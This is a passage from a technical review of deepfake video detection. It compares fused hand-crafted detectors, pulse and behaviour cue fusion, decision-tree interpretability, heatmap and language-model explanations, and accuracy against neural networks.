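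The majority vote could have missed 43 fakes only if the detectors tended to fail on the same videos. On their own, the mouth, blink and foreground detectors missed 33, 30 and 36 fakes, or 99 misses in total. A majority vote misses a fake only when at least two detectors do, so at least 86 of these misses must have been on videos that another detector also missed. If the errors were independent, about 47 would have been. These calculations assume that the votes came from the same trees as the single results. All three detectors depend on the same facial landmarks and mostly record extremes over the clip, so badly placed landmarks or an unusually long clip could cause errors in more than one of them.

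Kraetzer and colleagues ran into a more obvious case of overlap in 2022. Once they had added their two new blink detectors, three of the five detectors examined the eyes. They tested the combination on the same 240 Celeb-DF videos as in 2021:

| Rule | Kappa with three detectors | Kappa with five detectors | Correct verdicts out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.725 | 0.542 | 207, then 185 |
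| Weighted vote | 0.808 | 0.783 | 217, then 214 |

The new detectors even had an advantage, because the group trained them on all 590 videos in the Celeb-real part of the collection, and 60 of the 120 real test videos came from that same part.

Kraetzer and colleagues presume that the three eye detectors outvoted the two better ones, and some arithmetic supports this. The new detectors' kappas in cross-validation correspond to accuracies of about 68% and 66%. If all five detectors had made independent errors, the majority vote should have been about 89% accurate, but it was only 77% accurate. The new detectors may have done worse on the test videos than in cross-validation, but even if both had guessed at random, independent errors would still have given 81%. If the three eye detectors had always agreed, they would have decided every vote, and the result would have been no better than a single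 blink detector, at about 69%.

The weighted vote's performance fell less because the group now based the weights on kappa. The mouth detector received 0.372, the foreground detector 0.176, and the three eye detectors 0.159, 0.155 and 0.138. The best threshold moved from 0.65 to 0.5. Kraetzer and colleagues suggest that this again amounts to requiring the mouth detector and at least one other to agree. That is nearly right, but the other four weights add up to 0.63, so those detectors can overrule the mouth detector if they all agree. The three eye detectors have a combined weight of 0.45, more than the mouth detector, although they may all be reacting to the same badly drawn blink.

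Kraetzer and colleagues acknowledge that their weights assume independent detectors. They deliberately ignored their own minimum kappa of 0.4 to show the effect. Applying this minimum would have excluded both new detectors and the old blink detector. But it would not solve the overlap, because three good detectors can also fail on the same videos. Here the overlap was easy to find because the group knew what each detector measured. They warn that neural networks could overlap in the same way without anyone noticing.

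### Fusion as a defence against evasion

The Magdeburg group had a second reason for combining detectors. A forger who knows how a detector works can try to defeat it, for example by sharpening the teeth. Citing earlier work in forensics, Kraetzer and colleagues argue that tools with different approaches should be harder to deceive when combined. Siegel and colleagues had made a similar argument, but added that such combinations run more slowly and are much harder to interpret. Neither paper tested the idea against a forger trying to evade detection.

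How much protection fusion gives depends on the rule. Under the 2021 weighted vote, a forger can evade the whole system by defeating only the mouth detector, because the other two detectors together cannot reach the threshold. Defeating both of the others also works, so the rule gives a forger one more way through than the mouth detector alone would.

The 2021 majority vote is harder to fool because the forger has to defeat two of the three detectors. But a face swap can copy natural blinks from the original video without special effort, which may defeat one of them. With five detectors, convincing eyes alone are enough to fool the majority.

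If a video were called fake whenever any detector flagged it, a forger would have to defeat every detector. On S9, if the detectors' errors were independent, this rule would catch 99.9% of ordinary fakes but also flag 67% of real videos. Kraetzer and colleagues mention that forensic scientists hesitate to use fusion because a badly chosen combination can reduce accuracy and because fusion makes results harder to validate. They recommend testing each detector and each fusion rule under several conditions, taking the detectors' confidence into account where possible, and keeping the process open to audit and human oversight.

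### Letting a network combine the cues

The votes above apply one fixed rule to every video. A neural network can instead learn how two cues relate from moment to moment. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, tried this with the pulse and facial behaviour. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers the pulse from ordinary video by measuring the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat.

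They made 594 face swaps and 594 motion-transfer videos (a form of reenactment) from 198 real videos of 81 people who had worn a pulse sensor during filming. They used the sensor data to check how each type of forgery affects the pulse. The heart rate recovered from real videos differed from the sensor's by 3.1 beats a minute on average. The error rose to 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer, so a face swap preserves part of the original person's pulse, much as it preserves blinks.

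The detector works on clips of 160 frames and describes each frame in two ways. A network trained to estimate the pulse supplies 96 numbers. The program OpenFace supplies 26, which are its own confidence, six measurements of head position, two gaze angles and the strength of 17 facial muscle movements. The next step, co-attention, links the two descriptions:

1. The network converts both descriptions of every frame into lists of the same length.
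2. For each frame, it compares the pulse list with the behaviour lists of all frames in the clip and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one.
3. It uses these weights to average the behaviour information, and adds the result to the pulse list.
4. It does the same in the other direction, from behaviour to pulse.
5. It averages both results over time, joins them, and passes them to a small network that labels the clip real or fake.

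Yang and colleagues compared this with each cue alone and with two simpler combinations. Concatenation averages each cue over time and joins the two resulting lists. The weighted sum uses a single learned balance between the cues. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the AUC over five rounds of testing, each on people absent from the training data.

| Method | Face swaps | Motion transfer |
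|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.930 ± 0.036 |
| Pulse only | 0.893 ± 0.043 | 0.953 ± 0.024 |
| Concatenation | 0.902 ± 0.043 | 0.955 ± 0.032 |
| Weighted sum | 0.886 ± 0.038 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |
| Co-attention | 0.928 ± 0.057 | 0.968 ± 0.028 |

Behaviour alone does not help detect face swaps, as expected if the swap keeps the original person's movements. Adding it by concatenation or a weighted sum hardly changes the result. Co-attention has the highest average on both kinds of fake, but its lead over the better simple combination is only 0.027 on face swaps and 0.007 on motion transfer, well below the variation between rounds. The lead could still be real if co-attention scored higher in every round, but Yang and colleagues report only the averages and spreads.

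They also trained the detector further on Celeb-DF and tested it on the same dataset, where it reached an accuracy of 91.2% and an AUC of 0.861. They acknowledge that this was not a cross-dataset test. The AUC is more informative than the accuracy because fakes far outnumber real videos in Celeb-DF.

Another experiment from the same month found the opposite ranking, with concatenation ahead of attention. Harrag and Aldwairi (2026), in *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection*, combined a pulse signal with 64 numbers that describe coarse patterns in a picture of the lips. They tested on fakes from seven programs that animate a face to match speech. The pulse signal alone had an AUC of 0.824 and the lips alone 0.827. Concatenation raised the AUC to 0.891, but attention lowered it to 0.810. Their version of attention ran in one direction only,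 so the pulse could influence which lip information the network used but could not contribute information of its own.

Harrag and Aldwairi then left one program at a time out of the training data and tested on the fakes that program made. Concatenation had the best average AUC, 0.798, against 0.752 for the pulse and 0.729 for the lips. Yet it was worse than the better single cue for three of the seven programs. For SadTalker it scored 0.727, while the pulse alone scored 0.865. As in the Magdeburg group's votes, a cue that failed on a new kind of fake worsened the combined result even when the other cue still worked. Using the better cue for each program would have given an average of 0.818, but an investigator would need to know in advance which cue that was.

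Learned combinations are also harder to interpret. The 2021 weighted vote can be described in one sentence, and anyone can check it from the three verdicts. The co-attention detector uses 26 named behaviour measurements and 96 unnamed pulse numbers, and its first step mixes even the named measurements together. An expert could show which frames the network linked, but could not explain the link in terms such as "the pulse did not rise when the person smiled". The most interpretable measurement that Yang and colleagues tested was the average difference between the recovered pulse and the sensor's. A single threshold on this difference separated real videos from motion transfer with an AUC of 0.934, and from face swaps with an AUC of 0.655. But it requires a sensor recording of the person in the video, which an investigator will almost never have.

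Even the label "pulse" may overstate what the signal measures. Harrag and Aldwairi do not claim that it comes from the heart, since their real and fake videos also differed in frame rate. One of their other combinations, a gate, calculates how much weight to give the pulse signal and the lips in each video. These weights are easy to report in court, but they caution that the weights do not directly measure how much each cue contributed to the detector's accuracy. *DF-MoE* (2026) uses more named cues, including head pose, gaze, pulse and facial expression, and again leaves their combination to a neural network. Because a network combines the cues, a court can learn which ones the system examined but not how it reached its verdict.

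## What the decision trees reveal, and how networks are explained instead

Siegel and colleagues consider the main advantage of hand-crafted features to be that a person can follow and check how a detector reached its verdict. In *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features*, they inspected their decision trees to see whether the detectors had learned what the experts intended.

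Their argument has four steps:

1. Every feature has a meaning that its designers stated in advance, such as the speed of the left eyelid.
2. A decision tree shows which features decided a case and at which thresholds.
3. An expert can compare each test in the tree with what the designers expected of that feature.
4. The expert can therefore find faulty rules and explain wrong verdicts.

A neural network usually fails at the first step.

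Siegel and colleagues wrote down their expectations for all 37 features. They then noted which features each tree used, at what thresholds and how far from the root (the first test), and compared the trees trained on TIMIT-DF, DFD and Celeb-DF. They carried out only part of the fourth step, finding a rule that changed direction between collections but leaving the study of individual misclassified videos to future work. They describe the trees in words but don't print them or their thresholds, so other researchers would have to retrain the detectors to repeat the inspection.

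### What the trees selected

| Tree | Features it used | How they compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Blink, trained on TIMIT-DF or Celeb-DF | The six eyelid speeds | Opening and closing speeds differed more in fakes; thresholds depended on the collection |
| Blink, trained on DFD | Share of time with open eyes, shortest time with open eyes | Not reported |
| Mouth | Measures of detail, except Sobel edges | Less detail in fakes, as expected |
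| Foreground | FAST and SIFT ratios, frames without a face | Less detail in fakes, as expected; missing faces had opposite meanings in different collections |
| Joined features | Mostly mouth features, plus the fastest left-eyelid movement and the lowest SIFT ratio | Thresholds again depended on the collection |

The mouth result is good evidence for the argument because Siegel and colleagues had predicted that fakes would show less detail in the teeth, and the trees could have contradicted that prediction. The blink result is weaker evidence because either outcome would have fitted. The list of expectations includes the relation between opening and closing speeds as a possible sign of forgery, but does not specify whether the difference should be larger or smaller in fakes.

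The DFD blink tree did not use the eyelid speeds. Given the same 13 measurements, the detector relied on different signs of forgery in different datasets, which suggests that it had learned peculiarities of each one.

The trees trained on joined features used only one blink feature and one foreground feature, so Siegel and colleagues conclude that these kinds of features are less suitable than mouth features. But the foreground feature, the lowest SIFT ratio, was used in the first test, which every video goes through. The C4.5 algorithm chooses that test by how much it reduces uncertainty about the class, relative to how finely it divides the videos. By this measure, the lowest SIFT ratio was more useful as a first test than any mouth feature.

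The position of this feature may also help explain why the joined tree did badly when trained on TIMIT-DF and tested on Celeb-DF. If the first threshold is wrong for a new collection, many videos go down the wrong branch, where the remaining tests were chosen for different videos. In a vote between three separate trees, the same mistake would affect only one vote.

Siegel and colleagues also noticed that training on Celeb-DF produced a smaller tree. They attribute this to the dataset's better fakes, which have fewer usable signs of manipulation. The amount of data may matter too, because C4.5 tends to grow larger trees from more examples. TIMIT-DF had 1,070 training videos and Celeb-DF had 240. Training on 240 videos from each would help separate the two explanations.

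### A rule that changed direction

The most revealing feature was the number of frames in which the software could not find a face. Siegel and colleagues had expected more such frames in fakes. The trees trained on TIMIT-DF and DFD matched this expectation, treating even one such frame as a sign of a fake, but the tree trained on Celeb-DF treated it as a sign of a real video.

Siegel and colleagues suspect the cause is how the videos were filmed. TIMIT-DF shows volunteers facing the camera, while the celebrities in Celeb-DF sometimes turn sideways, and the landmark model cannot process faces in profile.

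That explanation seems incomplete, because a face swap keeps the target's pose, so a fake made from an interview with side views should contain the same side views. The choice of real videos may explain the difference. Only half of the 120 real Celeb-DF videos came from the part of the collection that its makers used to produce fakes. If people turn away from the camera more often in the other half, a missing face could help the tree classify those videos as real even though it has nothing to do with forgery.

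In either case, the rule is unreliable outside the dataset it was learned from. For example, an investigator might run the TIMIT-DF tree on a genuine interview in which the guest briefly turns to the host. The software would lose the face, and the tree would count that as evidence of a fake.

The accuracy of 56.67% on unfamiliar Celeb-DF videos shows that something went wrong but does not show the cause. The reversed rule may even have raised the detector's accuracy when it was trained and tested on Celeb-DF. An expert who reads the tree can spot the problem and remove the feature or restrict the detector to frontal footage.

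### Objections to the argument

The measurements themselves depend on machine learning, because the dlib model learned from labelled faces where to place its landmarks. An expert cannot explain why it put a point in a particular place, but an analyst can draw the points on the frame and see whether they fit the eye or mouth. Most of the features are highest or lowest values, so the analyst can start with the frames that produced them. This makes a misplaced landmark much easier to find than an error inside a network.

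Some features also mean little to a layperson. Few jurors could judge a minimum density of SIFT keypoints, for example. An analyst could mark the keypoints on the teeth in the suspect video and show a real mouth for comparison, but would find it harder to justify the threshold. The algorithm chose that number only because it separated the training videos, and an expert could not derive it from knowledge of teeth.

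Anyone could follow the blink tree's rules, but the tree labelled 404 of 430 real videos fake. Readable rules make such errors easier to find, provided someone looks for them and has suitable videos to test.

A feature may not even measure what its name suggests. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq, 2026) tested pulse detectors on fakes that animate a single photograph, which has no pulse to copy. A simple colour measurement called CHROM separated real videos from these fakes with an AUC of 0.998, while RhythmFormer, a network designed to recover the pulse, reached only 0.869. If the detectors were relying on the heartbeat, RhythmFormer should have scored higher, because it measures the pulse better.

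Harraq then changed the signal in several ways:

| Test on the photograph-based fakes | Result |
|---|---|
| Measure the background instead of the face | AUC 0.998 |
| Shuffle the order of the frames | AUC 0.521 |
| Keep only heart-rate frequencies (0.7–4 Hz) | AUC 0.943 |
| Keep only faster changes (4–12 Hz) | AUC 0.992 |
| Add an artificial pulse to the fakes | 2.5% pass as real, against 2.0% before |
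| Add very fast flicker (12–12.5 Hz) to real videos | 99.8% are classified as fake |

The detector was mainly picking up flicker between consecutive frames, which appears when software animates a still picture. The signal was not a pulse, because it also appeared in background areas such as walls and at 240 to 720 cycles a minute, faster than a human heart beats. The detector had also learned to recognize the source of a video. Face-based colour detectors trained on the Celeb-DF++ collection labelled more than 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake.

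These results support hand-crafted features in one respect, which is that their names can be tested. The name "pulse" implied that the signal should be absent from the background, so Harraq could test the name and show that it was wrong. An unnamed feature gives researchers no such prediction to test. Experts should therefore treat a feature's name as a hypothesis. The 2021 trees have had little testing of this kind. For example, nobody has checked whether the mouth features still work when the program measures a patch of the background.

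Combining detectors makes the reasoning harder to follow, as Siegel and colleagues concede. A person can still read a path through the joined tree, but may have to check the foreground, then the teeth, then the eyelids, with each test applying only to videos that gave particular results in the earlier tests. The weighted vote is easier to explain, although each of the three verdicts still comes from its own tree.

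### Heatmaps for neural networks

*Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also from Magdeburg, adopts a distinction made by the US standards institute NIST. A self-interpretable model, such as a decision tree, shows its own reasoning. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has reached its verdict. For deepfake detectors, it is usually a heatmap that colours the parts of a picture that mattered most. Common methods work as follows:

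- **Grad-CAM** measures how strongly the "fake" score depends on each of the network's internal maps of the picture, then adds the maps together with weights based on this.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the score and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share.
- **LIME** divides the picture into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score.
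- **SHAP** gives each segment credit for its average effect on the score across different combinations of the other segments.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not which flaws it detected there. In *Visualization of Deepfake detection using forensic methods*, Kadolkar gives the example of a highlighted face, which could indicate a blending error, unnatural lighting or inconsistent texture. Kadolkar tried to make the flaws themselves visible with five forensic techniques, including error level analysis and SIFT keypoints. The techniques highlighted some altered areas on the cheeks and forehead, but also marked unaltered areas with a lot of texture, such as hair, so traditional forensic visualizations can mislead people too.

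A heatmap may also highlight regions the detector did not rely on. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) tested this on images from FaceForensics++. For each explanation method, the researchers altered the segments it ranked as most important to mislead the detector. If the method had found the regions the detector relied on, the detector's accuracy should drop sharply. The table shows that accuracy after changes to the top three segments, for four types of fake. RISE and SOBOL, like LIME, alter parts of the image and record how the detector's score changes.

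| Explanation method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No segments altered | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |

LIME did best on three of the four types, and SHAP was slightly ahead on FaceSwap. All five methods were applied to the same detector, so an expert who used Grad-CAM++ could show a court regions that influenced the detector's decision much less than those LIME would have found.

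Methods that hide image segments have a weakness, because the resulting pictures look unlike the network's training data. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) replaced the usual alterations with ones generated to mislead the detector. In one example, the modified version of LIME highlighted an altered chin that the original version had missed. The new explanations took roughly five to ten times as long to compute, depending on the method.

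### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions that can seriously harm someone call for models people can understand from the start, rather than better explanations of opaque ones. In her view, explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

A simple explanation of a complex network must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the network, it could replace it. Users generally cannot tell which cases are wrong. The LIME and Grad-CAM++ results show how large the discrepancies can be.

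Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this rule.

The 2021 trees are readable, but some were barely better than guessing on unfamiliar videos, so the rule does not automatically favour them for detecting deepfakes. A network that was much more accurate on such videos could satisfy the rule if its makers also showed that nobody could build a better interpretable detector.

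### Explanations in words

Multimodal language models, which process pictures as well as text, can give written reasons for a verdict. In *EDVD-LLaMA*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to base such reasons on measurements. Their system samples 72 frames and uses dlib to locate the face, eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. It then calculates how much the blur, colour, texture and edges of the face change between consecutive frames.

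A language model receives these facial measurements with a summary of the video and writes a rationale. A second stage uses the rationale and the video to produce a verdict and a final explanation. The system was 84.75% accurate on the group's own test set, compared with 79.04% without the measurements, so they improved the verdicts as well as making the text sound more precise. On two other collections, Celeb-DF and WildDeepfake, the system scored 74.0% and 69.1%.

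The explanations are harder to evaluate. Sun and colleagues compared them with reference texts generated by another language model, which had received masks showing which pixels the forger had changed and instructions tailored to each type of forgery. The reference texts were therefore generated with the answer already supplied.

The similarity scores also say little about whether an explanation is right:

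| System | Accuracy of verdicts | Overlap with reference wording (ROUGE-L) | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 51.6% | 0.623 | 0.634 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 72.5% | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| EDVD-LLaMA | 84.75% | 0.701 | 0.714 |

Video-LLaVA was right only about half the time, yet its explanations scored nearly 90% as high as EDVD-LLaMA's. An explanation can probably get much of the score by using the usual vocabulary of skin texture, lighting and lip movement.

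One published example shows why people need to check the details of an explanation. EDVD-LLaMA correctly labels a video fake, and one of its reasons is that the nose jumps downwards out of proportion to the right eye. The coordinates it quotes show the nose moving down 4.1 pixels over two frame steps. It gives the eye's movement as 4.97 pixels, but the coordinates beside that figure differ by only 3.8. Neither eye figure supports the claim, because both are close to the nose's movement. The quoted numbers make this mistake easier to find than it would be in a vague remark about unnatural movement.

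### Whether the explanations are faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. *Omni-Fake* (2026) provides indirect evidence that written explanations may not be faithful. Its detector learns through rewards, including some for good explanations. Removing those rewards made the explanations much less similar to the reference texts but hardly changed detection, so the model could evidently reach much the same verdicts while giving worse reasons.

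*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in general-purpose models that had to compare pictures. Some noticed a difference but described it wrongly, for example reporting a change of colour as a change of position. Some also answered "yes" both when asked whether two pictures were the same and when asked whether they were different. *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes related faults in deepfake detection, where models can use shortcuts in the test data instead of flaws in the face, and can justify a verdict with distortions that do not exist.

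Human ratings are a useful check, but the studies are often small. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer vision experts rated ten descriptions from the new system and ten from an earlier dataset with human-written descriptions. The researchers resampled these ratings a million times and concluded that the two sets were roughly comparable in quality, but resampling cannot make up for having only three raters and so few pictures. In *Omni-Fake*, ten experts rated explanations for factual correctness and usefulness to non-experts, and their ratings agreed well with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. However, a factually correct description may have played no part in the verdict.

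Ordinary users tend to prefer simple explanations. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), participants found the simple version more useful in 46.5% of cases and the complex one in 38.3%. *LayLens* (2025) reports a stronger preference, 65.3%, among 15 people who each examined ten manipulated images. They rated the simplified explanations clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate. Four fifths said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes.

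That confidence may be misplaced. All ten images were manipulated, so the study could not show whether the explanations would persuade people that a real image was fake. In a better test, people would judge real and fake videos with and without explanations, including cases where the detector is wrong. Even a clear explanation would do harm if it made people accept the detector's mistakes. Both studies used still images, so neither tested how well people can check claims about movement.

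### Named measurements in complex models

Some researchers keep the expert-defined measurements but replace the single decision tree with a more powerful model. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (Benhama, Allili and Hamadene, 2026) calculates 68 named features of colour and lighting, texture, facial geometry, and compression traces in each of 20 consecutive frames. A recurrent network is then used to detect suspicious changes in these features over time.

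The system was 91.0% accurate on Celeb-DF v2 and 89.4% on WildDeepfake, a collection that it had not trained on. To find out which measurements mattered, Benhama and colleagues removed one group at a time and tested again on WildDeepfake:

| Features removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Geometry | 87.2% |
| Texture | 86.7% |
| Colour and lighting | 85.8% |
| Compression | 85.4% |

Benhama and colleagues argue that their features make decisions directly explainable without a post-hoc method, but this holds only for the inputs. The network combines 1,360 numbers per sequence (20 × 68) using about 150,000 adjustable weights (calculated from its published layer sizes). The table shows which feature groups matter on average, but an analyst would need another method to find out why the network called a particular video fake.

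Some features, such as the average redness of a face, are also easy to understand, but there is no obvious reason why they should be higher or lower in a fake. Rules that use them therefore can't be compared with prior knowledge, which is the third step of the interpretability argument. The importance of compression also needs the kind of test that Harraq ran, because compression can reveal which collection a video came from.

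*Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (2020) instead explains a network's output by comparing the suspect video with prototypes, which are typical patterns the network learns during training. An analyst can see which prototype the video resembles, but still has to work out which shared property mattered.

In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) reduced facial movement to a few basic patterns and used traditional classifiers. Detection was more accurate when the faces showed emotion. They also compared the classifiers' decisions with human judgements, and how closely the two matched depended on the context. Such comparisons can show whether a measurement corresponds to something people notice.

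Farooq, Javed and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight and Interpretable Deepfakes Detection Framework*, combined 850 measurements based on facial landmarks with 63 heart-rate features from seven regions of the face. They tested this system on a collection of videos of world leaders that includes face swaps, lip-syncing and faces driven by another person's movements. The system performed about as well as a neural network, and they consider it more interpretable.

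The heart-rate features need careful interpretation. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) reports that modern deepfakes can carry over the heartbeat from the original video, so a normal pulse does not show that a face is real. Harraq's results suggest that an abnormal signal may be unrelated to the pulse.

The classifier is also harder to read than the Magdeburg trees. It uses XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A person can read any one of these trees, but a verdict depends on all of them. Analysts commonly explain such verdicts with SHAP, a post-hoc method they also use for neural networks.

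## Accuracy compared with neural networks

Rudin's rule allows a black box only where no interpretable model has similar accuracy, so it matters how far hand-crafted features trail neural networks. In *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features*, Siegel and colleagues consider their detectors "only slightly worse" than a neural network on familiar videos, with a highest AUC of 0.960 against the network's 0.998. On unfamiliar videos, they describe their results as similar to a network's "if not better", because both fall from above 0.9 to below 0.7.

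Bondi, Cannas and colleagues (2020) report the network's figures in *Training Strategies and Data Augmentations in CNN-based DeepFake Video Detection*. They trained a convolutional network, EfficientNetB4, on each of four collections and tested each version on all four. Two of the collections, DFD and Celeb-DF, are also in the Magdeburg study.

### The four pairings in common

The two highest values, 0.960 for the Magdeburg detectors on DFD and 0.998 for the network on Celeb-DF, come from different tests. The table compares the detectors and the network on the same pairings of training and test data. For the Magdeburg detectors, it uses the weighted vote, which had the best AUC of their combinations.

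| Trained on | Tested on | Magdeburg weighted vote | Network, standard training | Network, augmented | Network, triplet | Network, triplet and augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD | DFD | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.982 |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| DFD | Celeb-DF | 0.556 | 0.754 | 0.842 | 0.759 | 0.809 |
| Celeb-DF | DFD | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.604 |

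Augmentation randomly alters the training pictures, here by flipping them, changing their brightness and colours, and compressing them. Triplet training teaches the network to give similar internal descriptions to faces of the same class, real or fake, and different descriptions to faces of different classes.

On familiar videos, "slightly worse" is a fair description of the vote's accuracy for DFD but understates the gap for Celeb-DF. There, the vote ranks a fake and a real video in the wrong order 4.5% of the time (counting each tie as half an error), compared with 0.2% for the network.

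On unfamiliar videos, only one pairing of training and test datasets supports the claim. When trained on Celeb-DF and tested on DFD, the vote performs as well as the standard network and better than both triplet versions. When trained on DFD and tested on Celeb-DF, the vote performs close to chance, while every version of the network scores at least 0.754.

The standard network fell below 0.7 in five of its twelve cross-dataset tests, but all five involved datasets that Siegel and colleagues did not use. In the two cross-dataset pairings that both groups tested, only the triplet versions fell below 0.7.

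Bondi and colleagues also found that augmentation improved generalization, raising the AUC by almost nine points in both shared cross-dataset pairings. More varied training data helped too. A network trained on DFDC, the largest collection, with 19,154 real and 100,000 fake videos, scored 0.826 on Celeb-DF and 0.923 on DFD after augmentation. Siegel and colleagues tried neither method on their decision trees.

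### How comparable the experiments are

The Magdeburg test sets are small. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.712 measured on 55 real and 55 fake videos has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so the apparent tie with the network doesn't rule out a clear advantage for either method. The score of 0.556, from 120 videos of each class, has a margin of about ±0.07, which is too small to explain the network's lead of 0.198.

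The choice of videos probably favoured the Magdeburg group. Their hand-picked DFD videos suit a detector that needs visible teeth, while Bondi and colleagues used the whole collection. All four results in which the vote beats a version of the network come from tests on DFD.

The comparison also favours the Magdeburg group because their AUC is for whole videos, while Bondi and colleagues scored single frames. Bondi and colleagues took 32 frames from each video, and averaging the scores of those frames would probably have raised the network's AUC by cancelling out some of the errors.

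The network had the advantage of more training data. The Magdeburg trees for DFD were trained on at most 110 videos. Bondi and colleagues split the 3,431 videos in the collection 720:140:140, which gives about 2,470 for training. The trees might have done better with that many.

Neither group reports keeping all of each person's videos in one subset, so faces seen in training may have improved both groups' results on test videos from the same collection. Bondi and colleagues suspected that augmentation hardly changed their results on the same collection because the training and test videos had similar settings.

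Siegel and colleagues claim more than the evidence so far supports. Their features can come close to a neural network's accuracy on well-filmed footage similar to the training videos, and they have matched a network on dissimilar videos in one small test. A fair comparison, which no one has yet made, would train the trees and the network on the same videos and score both on whole videos.

### General-purpose image descriptors

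Kaddar, Fezza and colleagues (2023), in *On the effectiveness of handcrafted features for deepfake video detection*, tested six hand-crafted descriptors originally developed for recognizing objects and textures. Each descriptor turns part of a picture into a list of numbers. The team applied them to the left eye, the right eye, the mouth and the whole face, then used support vector machines to separate real from fake. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

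One descriptor was SIFT, which finds keypoints and records the directions in which brightness changes around each one. The Magdeburg detectors only count the keypoints. Another descriptor, LBP-TOP, extends local binary patterns over time to describe how texture varies within a frame and from frame to frame.

Kaddar and colleagues tested SIFT on the FaceForensics++ collection. In their best-known result, it reached 83.50% accuracy on fakes made with NeuralTextures, which they report is better than deep-learning methods. Using particular parts of the face improved detection further. They also combined SIFT with LBP-TOP to capture flaws in both space and time.

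SIFT beat some networks on NeuralTextures fakes, but the result depends on which networks are compared. In the 2024 heatmap experiment, *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, NeuralTextures fakes were also the hardest of four types for the network, which still classified 92.4% of the pictures correctly. SIFT's result on this one difficult type therefore doesn't show that hand-crafted features are better in general.

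These descriptors are also harder to interpret than eyelid speed or tooth detail, because nobody had a particular reason to expect a given value to be higher in a fake.

*When Handcrafted Features and Deep Features Meet Mismatched Training and Test Sets* (2022) compares SIFT and histograms of oriented gradients with two kinds of network features on the same collection. The best network, Xception, was more than 99% accurate when the training and test fakes came from the same program, but results dropped sharply when the programs differed.

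### Missing flaws and memorized faces

The usual objection to hand-crafted detectors is that each one relies on a particular flaw and fails when a forger's software does not produce it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this a common limitation in *Implicit Identity Leakage*. They use "hand-crafted" loosely, but the objection applies at least as strongly to detectors based on fixed measurements. The blink detector, for example, lost its cue once face swaps began to inherit natural blinks.

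A network can in principle learn to detect any flaw present in its training examples, but it can also learn features unrelated to forgery. Dong and colleagues found evidence that networks learn whose face they are processing. Because a swapped face does not look exactly like either of the two people involved, a network can learn during training to treat some facial identities as real and others as fake, which is useless for videos of other people.

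Researchers froze networks trained only to separate real from fake, then trained one additional layer to recognize people from the networks' internal features. This layer succeeded to varying degrees, even on datasets the original networks had never processed. The features therefore contained information about identity, although the networks had not been trained to identify people.

Next, they estimated how much this information affected the verdicts. They divided each picture into a 16 × 16 grid and measured how much the "fake" score changed when the network received one square on its own. They subtracted these separate effects from the score for the whole picture:

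interaction = [f(whole picture) − f(blank)] − sum over all squares of [f(one square) − f(blank)]

Here f is the network's score. The remainder comes from combinations of squares. Dong and colleagues used this remainder to represent identity, because people recognize a face from the arrangement of its parts rather than from any single patch.

Used alone as a detector, the remainder had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.996 on FaceForensics++, on which all five networks had trained. On Celeb-DF, its AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Whatever the networks had learned from whole faces helped detect deepfakes in the dataset they had trained on, but not in Celeb-DF.

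The remainder may include more than identity, since a difference in lighting between the forehead and the chin, for example, also involves several squares. The experiment is better evidence that networks rely on patterns specific to their training collection than that those patterns always reflect identity.

To reduce the problem, Dong and colleagues made the network locate small altered areas instead of judging only the whole face. They created training pictures by swapping patches between a fake and its source, so they knew where the alterations were. As in the expert's approach, the designers decided what kind of evidence the network should use.

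*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) uses a general-purpose image network with frozen features to test how much of each benchmark a program can solve without forensic knowledge. It also cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

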